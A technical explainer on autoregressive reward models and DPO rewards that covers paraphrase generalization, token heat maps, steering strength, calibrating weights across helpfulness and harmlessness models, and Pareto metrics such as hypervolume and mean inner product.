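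Guessing would have given 50%, so training had given the log-probability rewards the opposite preference for the new words. This happened because the probabilities at each position add up to one. Suppose that, after the opening of a preferred phrase, training raises "yes" from 40% to 70%. The other words' probabilities shrink in proportion, so "certainly" falls from 20% to 10%. After the opening of a rejected phrase, training lowers "no" from 40% to 10%, and "nope" rises from 20% to 30%. "Nope" has gained 1.10 points of reward relative to "certainly", although neither word was in the training data. If the network carries both changes over to a new opening, it can rank the disagreeing answer higher.

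A trajectory-level model avoids this because it scores the network's internal summary of the whole response, and "yes" and "certainly" have similar summaries.

When both words follow the same opening, the two effects cancel. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified case. With one-token responses and only the last layer trained, the difference in reward between two unseen tokens never changes. DPO's reward starts at zero for every response, so two such tokens stay tied. An ARM does not subtract a reference term, so it would keep them in the starting model's order regardless of the labelers' preferences.

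The larger experiment used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy on each test set.

| Test set | Trajectory-level reward model | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
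| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Every form of the log-probability reward did worse on chat but as well or better on math and code. The math result did not always hold, however. When Razin and colleagues trained on RewardMATH instead, the log-probability rewards and the trajectory-level models both scored 97% on held-out problems from that dataset, but on RewardBench's math problems the log-probability rewards scored 52% and the trajectory-level models 99%.

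The two papers disagree in places. Lin, Seto and colleagues found no average gap on the training dataset, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points. Lin, Seto and colleagues also found that, for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO's reward was 11 points worse on RewardBench's reasoning problems, which is unexpected given the advantage on math and code in the table. The amount of data may explain the first disagreement. Razin's models went through 2,000 pairs five times and nearly memorized them, ranking over 99% correctly by the end. Lin and Seto's models trained on much larger datasets, for two passes at most.

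### How far these results carry over to ARMs

Most of these experiments used DPO's reward, which includes a reference model. Razin and colleagues also tested a version without the reference model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found the same pattern. That version's reward is a plain log-probability, like an ARM's, so ARMs very likely share the weakness. The size of the weakness in ARMs is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues trained their HH-RLHF ARM for a single pass and updated only a small adapter, which gives the model less opportunity to memorize exact words.

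The weakness may also do less damage in steering than in ranking. An ARM that recognizes only one way of phrasing a good answer can still steer the base model towards that phrasing. I worry more about the rejected side, where lowering the probability of "cruel" could raise the probability of a synonym that never appeared in the training data, and the steered model could then use it.

 

Developers can cheaply run the rewording test on their own ARM. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite both responses in each pair with as little word overlap as possible. They checked 40 rewrites by hand and found 39 valid, and a second model flagged 9 of all 400. If accuracy drops on the rewritten pairs, say from 70% to 60%, the ARM depends heavily on particular words. It would then be natural for developers to try making the training responses more varied, for example by adding rewrites of the training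 pairs with their original labels.

### What heat maps can and cannot show

A token heat map colors each word of a response by its token reward. In Xu and colleagues' example with "respect" and "ignore", the ARM's token rewards appear to pick out the words that mattered to the labelers.

The colors do show how the ARM will push at each position in that text, because the sampler uses the same numbers. They are much weaker evidence about the labelers' reasons, because the loss constrains only the total for each response. Suppose the labeler preferred "respect them" to "ignore them", and consider two ARMs with these invented probabilities:

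| | ARM 1 | ARM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "respect" as the first word | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "them" after "respect" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **"respect them"** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| "ignore" as the first word | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "them" after "ignore" | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **"ignore them"** | **0.05** | **0.05** |

Both ARMs have the same loss on this pair, but ARM 1's heat map marks "ignore" as the bad word, while ARM 2's marks the "them" that follows it. When used for steering, ARM 1 pushes the base model away from "ignore". ARM 2 treats the two first words alike and then discourages "them", perhaps in favor of "ignore insults", which may be good advice.

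Normalization determines the split only for an ideal ARM. For a trained ARM, the split also depends on the starting model and on how training generalizes from other pairs. If "ignore" appears mostly in rejected responses, training will move the model towards ARM 1.

Research on DPO's token rewards has had mixed results. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that training on whole responses can concentrate the reward on key tokens. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), however, DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across a pair of responses. The rewards were lower for a few mistakes, such as a wrong "13", but did not reflect subtler differences.

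Heat maps also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their DPO reward at different points in a run. The overall ranking gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% of tokens still overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. A heat map from a single checkpoint may therefore depend on when training stopped.

Editing the text is a better test of what an ARM has learned. If the ARM gives "ignore" a low reward in "ignore them", the developer can check whether the reward is just as low where ignoring something is the right advice, and whether a synonym also gets a low reward.

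### Steering at several values of beta

An ARM that ranks responses accurately may still steer generation poorly. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on graphs with ten points, where the preferred response was a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected response was an invalid route. The log-probability reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the trajectory-level model's 98.0%. But when the model that supplied this reward generated routes itself, none were valid. This matters because an ARM steers with its next-token probabilities, which are also what a model uses to generate routes.

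The developer therefore has to generate text from the same prompts with and without the ARM, at several values of β. In the earlier example with the opening words "There", "It" and "I", steering with the helpfulness ARM alone changes the probabilities as follows.

| β | "There" | "It" | "I" | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | 19% | 16% | 0.06 |
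| 1 | 77% | 15% | 8% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, the ARM alone effectively determines the choice. It favors "There" over "It" by only two to one, but "There" is now almost certain to be chosen. Small errors in the token rewards are amplified in the same way, so an ARM that helps at β = 1 can ruin the text at 0.1.

The KL divergence makes different settings comparable, so two ARMs should be compared at equal divergence rather than equal β. Because the sampler has both distributions at every step, it can compute the divergence for each token, sum the values over the response and average the sums over many responses.

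The attribute score should come from people or from a judge that had no part in labeling the training data. The ARM's own reward is not a valid test, since steering tends to raise it even if the ARM has learned nonsense. If the ARM works well, the attribute score rises as β falls, then levels off or drops once text quality declines. If the divergence grows but the score stays flat, the ARM is changing the wording without improving the attribute. If the score rises only when responses get longer, the judge may just favor long answers. The same sweep should include the starting model, before any preference training, as a control.

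### How well one ARM steered in GenARM's experiments

In Xu and colleagues' HH-RLHF test, the ARM won 48.0% of comparisons against DPO and lost 45.1%. The test used only 300 prompts, so the margin of error on that lead is about 11 points, and the result is best treated as a draw. The base model and the ARM each had 7 billion parameters, and steering took a forward pass through both for every token, while the DPO model took one. For a developer with one small model and one fixed preference, DPO would have been the better choice.

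The result against ARGS is more impressive, because the ARM-steered model won 65.3% of comparisons, far outside the margin of error, and the two methods generate text at nearly the same speed. This win is the best evidence that token rewards from an ARM guide generation better than a trajectory-level model's scores for fragments. Transfer Q uses a trajectory-level model more carefully, but it takes about a second per token, which is too slow for a chat service.

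ARMs are more worthwhile when the base model is large. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter ARM to steer the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open chat model, and recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO. For example, if the unsteered model had won 50% of its comparisons and the DPO model 70%, the steered model would have won more than 64%. The ARM increased the compute per token by only about a tenth.

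Best-of-16, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 complete responses from the base model, had a higher length-controlled win rate than steering with the ARM when GPT-4 supplied the reference answers. It also needs roughly 15 times as much compute for generation, so the ARM may still be the better choice. But a developer with enough compute to generate 16 responses per prompt should try best-of-16 before building an ARM.

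All of these models are old. The original LLaMA and Tulu 2 came out in 2023, and the newest models that Razin and colleagues trained are from 2024. Current base models have usually had a lot of preference training already, so an ARM may improve them less. It is unknown how much of the 70% would remain with such a model, but the sweep over β would measure this with little compute.

### Reasoning tasks

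*TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended token-level steering to mathematics. The reward model was trained on step-by-step solutions, which give it more precise feedback than a label for a complete answer. The system also added a router, a small trained component that sets how strongly the reward model guides the base model at each token. Accuracy rose by up to 22.4% over the base model and 8.4% over earlier token-level methods. The system also worked on larger base models without retraining.

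The abstract reports improvements on clinical questions and general instruction following too, so the math training did not spoil the model for other work. Steering at a fixed strength may be less forgiving. WisPaper's *TARo* (2026), a third-party summary of the paper, lists these scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024:

| | MATH500 (math) | MedXpertQA (clinical) | AlpacaEval (instructions) |
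|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| GenARM | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |

Only the 22.4-point gain on MATH500 matches a figure in the paper's abstract, so the other numbers are tentative. If they are right, GenARM's fixed strength produced most of the gain in math but lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. A developer who tested that ARM on math alone would have chosen a value of β that made the model much worse at everyday requests. Including everyday requests in the sweep would have revealed the problem before the developer combined the ARM with others.

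## Setting the weights when several models guide one base model

Developers can train a helpfulness ARM and a harmlessness ARM separately, then add their rewards with whatever weights a user asks for. The algebra behind this is exact for complete responses. But the weights reflect each dimension's relative influence only if the rewards are on the same scale, and training does not ensure that. When the scales differ, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 can give one dimension nearly all the influence. Developers should therefore measure and correct for each ARM's scale before letting users choose weights.

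### Why separately trained ARMs can be added

The KL-regularized optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability for a response by exp(reward/β). If the reward is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, the exponential turns the sum into a product:

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \alpha_i \log \pi_r^{(i)}(y \mid x)\Big) = \prod_i \big(\pi_r^{(i)}(y \mid x)\big)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

The prompt-dependent amounts that preference data leave undetermined still cancel, because their weighted sum is the same for every response to a prompt.

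The helpfulness and harmlessness rewards conflict, but the weights determine how much each one counts. With exact ARMs and the whole-response target, the product is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. Lin and colleagues object that separately trained ARMs may conflict when their rewards are added, so that the output does not match the requested preferences. This is not a problem in the exact case, but joint training can still help with inaccurate ARMs, mismatched scales and the error from normalizing at every token.

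*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same algebra to combine complete language models, each trained from a shared reference model on one reward. If all the models were trained with the same β, raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results is optimal for the weighted reward. With three equally weighted objectives, this method (MOD) achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. MOD generally did better than retraining a model for each weighting on summaries of Reddit posts, but worse when balancing harmlessness against humor. Separate training therefore reduced performance little on these tasks, although the models were policies rather than ARMs.

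The weighted sum also assumes that users would trade one attribute for another at a constant rate. With equal weights, a response that scores 6 points higher on helpfulness and 5 points lower on harmlessness than another gets the higher total, however dangerous it is. No choice of positive weights can express "as helpful as possible, but never below this level of safety". A developer who needs such a limit has to enforce it separately, for example with a filter on finished responses.

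### One step with three tokens

Suppose a user asks a borderline question and the response can begin with "Sure", "Sorry" or "Consider", with β = 1. The probabilities in the first three rows are invented, and the other rows give the sampler's results.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Consider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness ARM | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Harmlessness ARM | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
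| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

With equal weights, both exponents are 0.5, so the program multiplies each base probability by the square roots of the two ARM probabilities. "Sure" scores 0.60 × √0.55 × √0.05 = 0.099, "Sorry" scores 0.037 and "Consider" scores 0.088. Dividing each score by their sum, 0.224, gives the probabilities in the table.

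Shifting weight to harmlessness makes "Sure" less likely and "Sorry" more likely, as intended. But even with all the weight on harmlessness, the program writes "Sure" 14% of the time, because the base model gives it a high probability and β = 1 gives the reward only moderate influence.

### The scale of an ARM's rewards

Training an ARM with a smaller β_r means that larger log-probability differences are needed to represent the same preferences. Halving β_r therefore ideally doubles the log-probability difference between any two complete responses, which is the same as squaring the response probabilities and renormalizing.

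Suppose each of the three words is a complete response. Squaring and renormalizing the harmlessness ARM's probabilities changes "Sure" from 0.05 to about 0.01, "Sorry" from 0.60 to about 0.74 and "Consider" from 0.35 to about 0.25. Both versions of the ARM fit the same preference data equally well, each with its own β_r. But with the user's weights still at 0.5 and 0.5, the sampler's probabilities for the three words change from 0.44, 0.16 and 0.39 to 0.22, 0.28 and 0.51, so the most likely response changes from "Sure" to "Consider".

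The remedy follows from the loss. For an ideal ARM, the reward that explains people's choices is β_{r,i} log π_r^{(i)}, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \prod_i \big(\pi_r^{(i)}(y \mid x)\big)^{\alpha_i \beta_{r,i}/\beta}$$

The calibrated exponent is therefore α_i β_{r,i}/β, whereas GenARM's sampling rule uses α_i/β. In the example, the squared ARM has β_r = 0.5, so its exponent becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which undoes the squaring and restores the original result.

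The same correction applies to Shi and colleagues' method if the combined models were trained with different values of β.

After calibration, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of labelers prefer the higher-scoring response, whatever the attribute. This common unit makes the weights comparable between ARMs, but it measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If nearly everyone agrees that one response is slightly more polite, the reward difference is large even though the improvement is trivial. Someone therefore still has to decide how much each attribute should count.

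### Evidence that unequal scales matter

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) measured the scale problem in a related system. The system generates seven candidate continuations at each step and scores them with three DPO-trained adapters, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It then selects a continuation using a weighted sum of the scores and a tournament between the candidates.

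An adapter's influence on the ranking by weighted score is provably proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates. The median standard deviations were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, the implied shares of influence were about 52%, 39% and 9%, so honesty had about a quarter of the influence its weight suggested.

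To correct this, they subtract each adapter's average score across the candidates and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, a combined measure of quality, honesty and safety fell from 0.741 to 0.524. As expected from the shares, honesty fell the most, quality fell somewhat less, and safety did not change significantly.

Differences between the adapters may not explain the whole drop, because Karmakar and colleagues removed normalization everywhere, including from the final choice of a continuation. Without normalization, the tournament ratings outweighed the adapters' scores in that choice by a factor of 524, whereas the two had roughly equal influence before.

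Normalization also gave users little control. Across seven weightings, the correlation between an attribute's weight and its measured score was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. The honesty score was 0.649 with all the weight on honesty, but 0.694 with the weight split between helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights need comparable scales to be meaningful, but comparable scales cannot compensate for models that barely change the attribute they were trained on.

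To adapt this normalization, it is better to scale each ARM by one fixed factor, estimated over many prompts, than to rescale it at every token. When someone asks for a soup recipe, the harmlessness ARM may score the likely next words almost equally. Dividing those scores by their tiny standard deviation would inflate noise until it counted as much as a real safety concern. A fixed factor keeps the rewards small where the attribute hardly matters.

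### Balance and total strength

The ratio of the exponents sets the balance between the attributes, and their sum sets how strongly the ARMs together steer the base model. In GenARM's sampling rule, the exponents sum to 1/β whenever the weights α add up to one, so α changes the balance and β changes the strength.

In the three-token example, holding the balance equal and changing only β gives the following results.

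| β | Sum of exponents | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Consider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 52% | 16% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 16% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 29% | 16% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 10% | 11% | 79% |

Strengthening the steering by lowering β mainly favors "Consider", to which both ARMs assign fairly high probability. This would reduce the number of responses beginning with "Sure" without producing more refusals, but a developer who saw too many of those responses might put more weight on harmlessness instead.

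A scale error in one ARM changes both the balance between the ARMs and the overall strength of their guidance. For example, squaring the harmlessness ARM's probabilities at equal weights has the same effect as leaving them unchanged, setting the weights to 2/3 for harmlessness and 1/3 for the other ARM, and lowering β from 1 to 0.67.

If calibration gives the ARMs different scale factors, the sum of the exponents changes as the user moves weight from one ARM to the other. This also changes how strongly the stylistic tendencies the ARMs share affect the text. To isolate the effect of the balance between the ARMs, a developer can adjust β for each preference vector so that the average KL divergence from the base model stays the same.

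### GenARM's hand-set rule

Xu and colleagues did not use weights that sum to one in their experiment with two ARMs. They chose the exponents directly, with the rule

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{helpful}}}{\beta} + 0.2\,\frac{\alpha_{\text{harmless}}}{\beta} = 1$$

and varied the helpfulness exponent from 0 to 1. The paper gives no derivation for the factor of 0.2. Under this rule, the harmlessness exponent can be as high as 5, so steering gets stronger as the balance shifts toward harmlessness. The table applies the rule to the three-token example.

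| Helpfulness exponent | Harmlessness exponent | Sum | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Consider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 76% | 3% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 | 17% | 26% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 4 | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Under this rule, 90% of responses at the harmlessness end begin with "Sorry", compared with 43% when the exponents sum to one. Equal exponents under the rule are 0.83 each.

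The rule favors harmlessness where the calibrated formula would favor helpfulness. The helpfulness ARM had β_r = 0.5 and the harmlessness ARM had β_r = 0.01, so with equal weights the calibrated harmlessness exponent would be one fiftieth of the helpfulness exponent. Halfway through the sweep, the rule instead makes the harmlessness exponent five times the helpfulness exponent. If both ARMs had been ideal, harmlessness would have had 250 times the influence of helpfulness at that point.

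More likely, the harmlessness ARM was far from ideal. With β_r this small, a confident preference requires a log-probability difference in the hundreds, which one pass through a small dataset probably does not produce. Its rewards may have been so much smaller than assumed in the formula that they had no visible effect without a larger exponent. If so, the 0.2 was a sensible correction found by trial and error, but it applies only to those two ARMs. The value of β_r in a configuration file is therefore not a reliable guide to the scale of an ARM's rewards.

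When Lin and colleagues reran GenARM as a baseline, they set β = 1 and used weights that sum to one, so the exponent at the harmlessness end was 1, compared with 5 in the original experiment. They report that GenARM's results were clustered, with gaps between them, and say that separate training caused its poor match to user preferences. Mismatched reward scales could produce the same pattern. If one ARM's rewards are effectively five times as large, a weight of 0.5 gives it 83% of the influence, so half of an evenly spaced sweep covers only the range from 83% to 100%. Lin and colleagues used the same β_r for both ARMs, but that does not rule out a mismatch in scale.

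### Calibrating on held-out responses

A developer can measure the scale of each ARM instead of inferring it from β_r. The data should be pairs of responses from the base model, labeled for the attribute in question, because that is the kind of text the ARM will steer. For each pair, the developer computes the difference d between the ARM's log-probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, then finds the number b_i that minimizes the average of

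$$-\log \sigma(b_i\, d)$$

This is the training loss with the ARM frozen and only the scale b_i fitted. The fitted b_i replaces β_{r,i} in the calibrated exponent, which becomes α_i b_i/β. Each ARM has only one number to fit, so a few hundred pairs should usually be enough. b_i would equal β_{r,i} for an ideal ARM, but it shrinks toward zero for an ARM that often ranks pairs wrongly, which reduces that ARM's influence.

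Suppose a log-probability difference of 40 in the helpfulness ARM corresponds to a 73% preference, and a difference of 10 in the harmlessness ARM corresponds to the same preference. The fitted factors are then 1/40 = 0.025 and 1/10 = 0.1. With equal weights, the exponents are 0.0125/β and 0.05/β, or 0.2 and 0.8 when β = 0.0625. In the three-token example, a user who asks for an equal balance would therefore get the row for weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

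The rewards are now in units of preference, so β has to be in those units too. The strength of the steering depends on the sum of the exponents, which is 1 here, so the small β in this calculation does not mean the steering is extreme.

Differences in response length can distort the fit. The developer can check for this by adding the difference in length as a second variable. If b_i changes a lot, the first fit partly measured a preference for short or long responses, and the developer should fix this before calibrating.

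A single factor b_i for each ARM can be right only on average across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) tested a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences by scoring 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and comparing the scores with their ranks. The relationship deviated from perfect calibration for most prompts, and the size of the deviation varied. That reward model was trajectory-level, but there is no obvious reason why ARMs would avoid the problem. Developers can fit b_i separately for everyday requests and for attempts to elicit harmful answers. If the two values differ greatly, the same weights will produce different balances on the two kinds of prompt.

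The final check is to generate responses at several preference vectors and have independent judges score them. If nearly all the change in scores happens between harmlessness weights of 0 and 0.1, the harmlessness exponent is still too large. If the result that should appear at equal weights appears at a harmlessness weight of 0.1, harmlessness has about nine times too much influence, and dividing its factor by nine is a reasonable next attempt.

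### When the ARMs disagree about a token

The sampler adds up log-odds for any two candidate tokens. In the three-token example, the base model favors "Sure" over "Sorry" by 1.39, the logarithm of 0.60/0.15. The helpfulness ARM adds 1.70 in favor of "Sure", and the harmlessness ARM adds 2.48 in favor of "Sorry". Equal weights with β = 1 halve the two ARM contributions, which then mostly cancel, leaving a net 0.39 in favor of "Sorry". This is smaller than the base model's 1.39, so "Sure" remains more likely than "Sorry".

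Two ARMs that strongly disagree about a choice can produce the same sum as two ARMs with weak preferences. A developer might want the system to be more careful when the ARMs strongly disagree, but the sum does not distinguish the two cases.

Sampling can also produce a mixture of extreme responses instead of a compromise. At equal weights, 44% of responses begin with "Sure" and 16% with "Sorry". Average helpfulness and harmlessness might look balanced even though some users get full compliance and others get a refusal. Always taking the most likely token avoids the mixture, but then a small change in the weights can have no effect or switch every response to a different opening.

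Strong steering makes the outcome more sensitive to the weights. At β = 1, moving 0.1 of the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness divides the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" by 1.5. At β = 0.1, where steering is stronger, the same change divides them by 66. If no token suits both ARMs, as with a yes-or-no question, a small change in the weights can then switch the output almost entirely from the token one ARM scores highest to the token the other does.

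### CAGE replaces the fixed sum with a game

Chen and colleagues argue that adding rewards directly can ignore conflicts between objectives. Their method, CAGE (Common-Agency Games for Alignment), treats each objective as a player in a game and solves that game at every token. It uses existing ARMs without further training.

The program first runs the base model and the ARMs and keeps 50 candidate tokens. For each candidate, an objective's reward q is the ARM's log-probability minus the base model's. Each objective then offers an incentive for every candidate, between zero and its weight times q. An objective gains when tokens it values become more likely, but it pays for the incentives it offers. The total incentive Y changes the base model's probabilities according to

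$$\pi(v) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{Y(v)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where v is a candidate token and τ plays the role of β. The solver computes the best offer for each objective while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the offers stop changing. The program then writes the most likely token.

The result is closer to a weighted sum than this description suggests. Chen and colleagues proved that, with J objectives, the equilibrium maximizes the weighted sum of rewards, minus Jτ times the KL divergence from the base model, minus a penalty that depends on the token whose probability falls most relative to the base model. With two objectives and τ = 0.1, cutting a token to a tenth of its base probability incurs a penalty of at least 0.46 points. This limits how far the objectives can suppress any candidate token. But the reward weights are fixed, so an ARM with inflated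 log-probability differences would still have too much influence.

The paper does not explain how the program handles negative rewards. The ARM's probabilities and the base model's each add up to one, so if the ARM makes some tokens more likely than the base model does, it must make others less likely. For those tokens, the reward q is negative, so no incentive can be both at least zero and at most q.

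The choice could matter a great deal. In the three-token example, the harmlessness ARM's reward for "Sure" is log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48. With an ordinary weighted sum, equal weights and β = 1, "Sure" has a probability of 22%. Replacing negative rewards with zero raises it to 48%, because the ARM can no longer discourage any token. Adding a constant to all of an objective's rewards would avoid this in a weighted sum, but in CAGE it would also change the limits on the incentives.

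In the experiments, CAGE balanced helpfulness and harmlessness much better than GenARM. With Alpaca-7B as the base model, CAGE's hypervolume, a measure of how good and how varied the available trade-offs are, was 261, compared with 111 for GenARM. With the 65-billion-parameter version, it was 356, compared with 262. The advantage nearly disappeared on a task that added humor as a third objective, where CAGE scored 7.26 and GenARM scored 7.17. CAGE was clearly better at trading helpfulness against humor, but GenARM was better at trading harmlessness against humor.

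These results do not show that the game itself is responsible. The GenARM baseline used exponents that summed to 1. Ignoring the extra penalty, CAGE with two objectives and τ = 0.1 corresponds to a weighted sum with β = 0.2, which is five times as strong. CAGE also subtracts the base model's log-probability from each reward, while GenARM does not. Isolating the game's effect would require comparing CAGE with a fixed weighted sum of the same rewards at β = 0.2, and that comparison is missing.

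CAGE also took three times as long as GenARM with the same two ARMs, at 67.0 seconds per prompt instead of 22.3 on one A100 GPU. If every response reached the 512-token limit, that would be about 0.13 seconds per token instead of 0.04. Both methods need three forward passes per token, so most of the difference presumably comes from the solver. The problem it solves is the same size for any base model, so the relative slowdown should be smaller with a larger base model. Calibrated exponents and a lower β are still worth trying first, because neither adds any time per token.

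## Measuring the trade-off, and comparing separate with joint training

Two research groups found that a single ARM trained on all the attributes gave better trade-offs than separate ARMs. A third group reran one of these joint models and found that separate ARMs did better. The first two comparisons also disadvantaged the separate ARMs in several ways, so it is unclear from the published scores which approach produces better responses. Speed and how often the set of attributes is likely to change are more reliable reasons to choose one approach over the other.

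### Sweeping the preference vector

To measure a trade-off, a developer picks several preference vectors, generates responses to the same test prompts with each one, and averages the scores for each attribute. Each vector gives one point on a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness. Lin and colleagues moved the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 points. For three attributes they used 36 vectors, only 6 of which gave weight to all three.

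One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the measured Pareto front. A front further from the origin means better responses, a longer front means a wider range of choices, and a gap means the tested weights did not produce some balances. The developer should also check that the points lie along the front in the order of their weights.

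Xie and colleagues published such sweeps for two prompts. The table shows part of the sweep for a prompt that asks how to vandalize a classroom. It compares two jointly trained ARMs, PARM by Lin and colleagues and UniARM by Xie and colleagues. Higher scores are better.

| Helpfulness weight | PARM, helpfulness | PARM, harmlessness | UniARM, helpfulness | UniARM, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
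| 1.0 | 8.31 | −34.50 | 14.38 | −44.25 |
| 0.7 | 4.68 | −32.00 | 5.97 | −34.75 |
| 0.5 | 11.13 | −36.25 | 1.64 | −16.00 |
| 0.4 | −3.64 | −5.59 | 0.78 | 6.00 |
| 0.3 | −5.69 | 15.69 | −1.79 | 8.94 |
| 0.0 | −5.28 | 15.32 | −1.68 | 18.13 |

With UniARM, the scores change fairly steadily. With PARM, harmlessness hardly changes until the helpfulness weight drops below 0.5, and then the answer goes from instructions to a refusal within two steps. This is only one prompt, and UniARM's developers chose it, but it shows that joint training can also leave the kind of gaps that Lin and colleagues blame on separate training.

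### Hypervolume

Hypervolume (HV) condenses a front into one number. For two attributes, it is the area between the front and a reference point that stands for poor performance on both. Suppose a sweep with three preference vectors gives these results:

| Helpfulness weight | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), each result covers the rectangle between it and the origin, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. The covered region has a height of 4 for helpfulness from 0 to 1, 3 from 1 to 3, and 1 from 3 to 4, so the hypervolume is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11.

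Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which result. If the first and last rows swapped scores, so that asking for harmlessness produced the most helpful and least harmless answers, the hypervolume would still be 11.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), a model that always scored (3, 3) would have a hypervolume of 9, and the hypervolume of the front in the example is 22% larger. With the reference point at (−10, −10), the model's hypervolume is 169 and the front's is 191, a difference of only 13%. The papers by Lin, Xie, and Chen and colleagues all define hypervolume relative to a reference point without giving its value, so their hypervolumes are comparable only within each paper.

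The choice of preference vectors also affects the measured hypervolume. Chen and colleagues tested their game-based method on top of PARM and got a hypervolume of 177 with their default settings. With six other settings, tested on a different grid of vectors, they got between 233 and 275. The change of grid probably explains part of the difference, because the default test left out helpfulness weights of 0, 0.9 and 1, where the most extreme responses usually occur.

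### Mean inner product

The mean inner product (MIP) does take the weights into account. For each preference vector, the developer multiplies each attribute's score by its weight and adds the results, then averages these sums over all the vectors. In the example, the weighted scores are 4, 3 and 4, so the MIP is 3.67. If the first and last rows are swapped, the MIP drops to 1.67, so the developer can see that the control is reversed.

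MIP mixes two things that a developer would want to know separately. If ᾱ_i is the average weight on attribute i across the sweep and q̄_i is its average score, then

$$\text{MIP} = \sum_i \bar{\alpha}_i\, \bar{q}_i + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_i, q_i)$$

The first sum measures how good the responses are overall. The second measures control through the covariance, which is positive when an attribute's score tends to rise with its weight. In the example the two parts are 2.67 and 1.00, and reversing the control changes the second to −1.00. A model that ignored the weights would score zero on the second part but could still have a high MIP if its responses were good. None of the three papers reports the two parts separately.

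Percentage changes in MIP mean very little, because reward scores have no natural zero. Lin and colleagues report that PARM raised MIP by 223.8%, from 0.80 to 2.59. Adding 10 points to every harmlessness score would leave all comparisons between responses unchanged, but the MIPs would become 5.80 and 7.59, so the same difference of 1.79 would be an increase of 31%.

The attribute with the wider range of scores also dominates MIP. On the charts in a talk by Lin and colleagues, harmlessness runs from about −15 to 10 and helpfulness from about −2 to 6. A change of a tenth of the range therefore affects MIP about three times as much for harmlessness as for helpfulness. Rescaling one attribute does not change the ratio of two hypervolumes, provided the reference point is rescaled in the same way.

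### GenARM's test with two attributes

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments instead of either metric. They steered Alpaca-7B with a helpfulness ARM and a harmlessness ARM, generated responses to 500 prompts, and had GPT-4 compare each response with the unsteered model's. GPT-4 judged the two attributes separately, with instructions to ignore harm when judging helpfulness. A model's score on an attribute was its percentage of wins plus half its percentage of ties, so a model no different from the base model would score about 50% on both.

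The ARMs were compared with two methods that train the base model itself. Rewarded soups trains one model per attribute and averages their parameters, while multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a new model for every preference vector. The ARMs gave a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and one comparable to multi-objective reinforcement learning, without retraining for each preference vector. With 500 prompts, each score has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so a small difference between two fronts could be noise.

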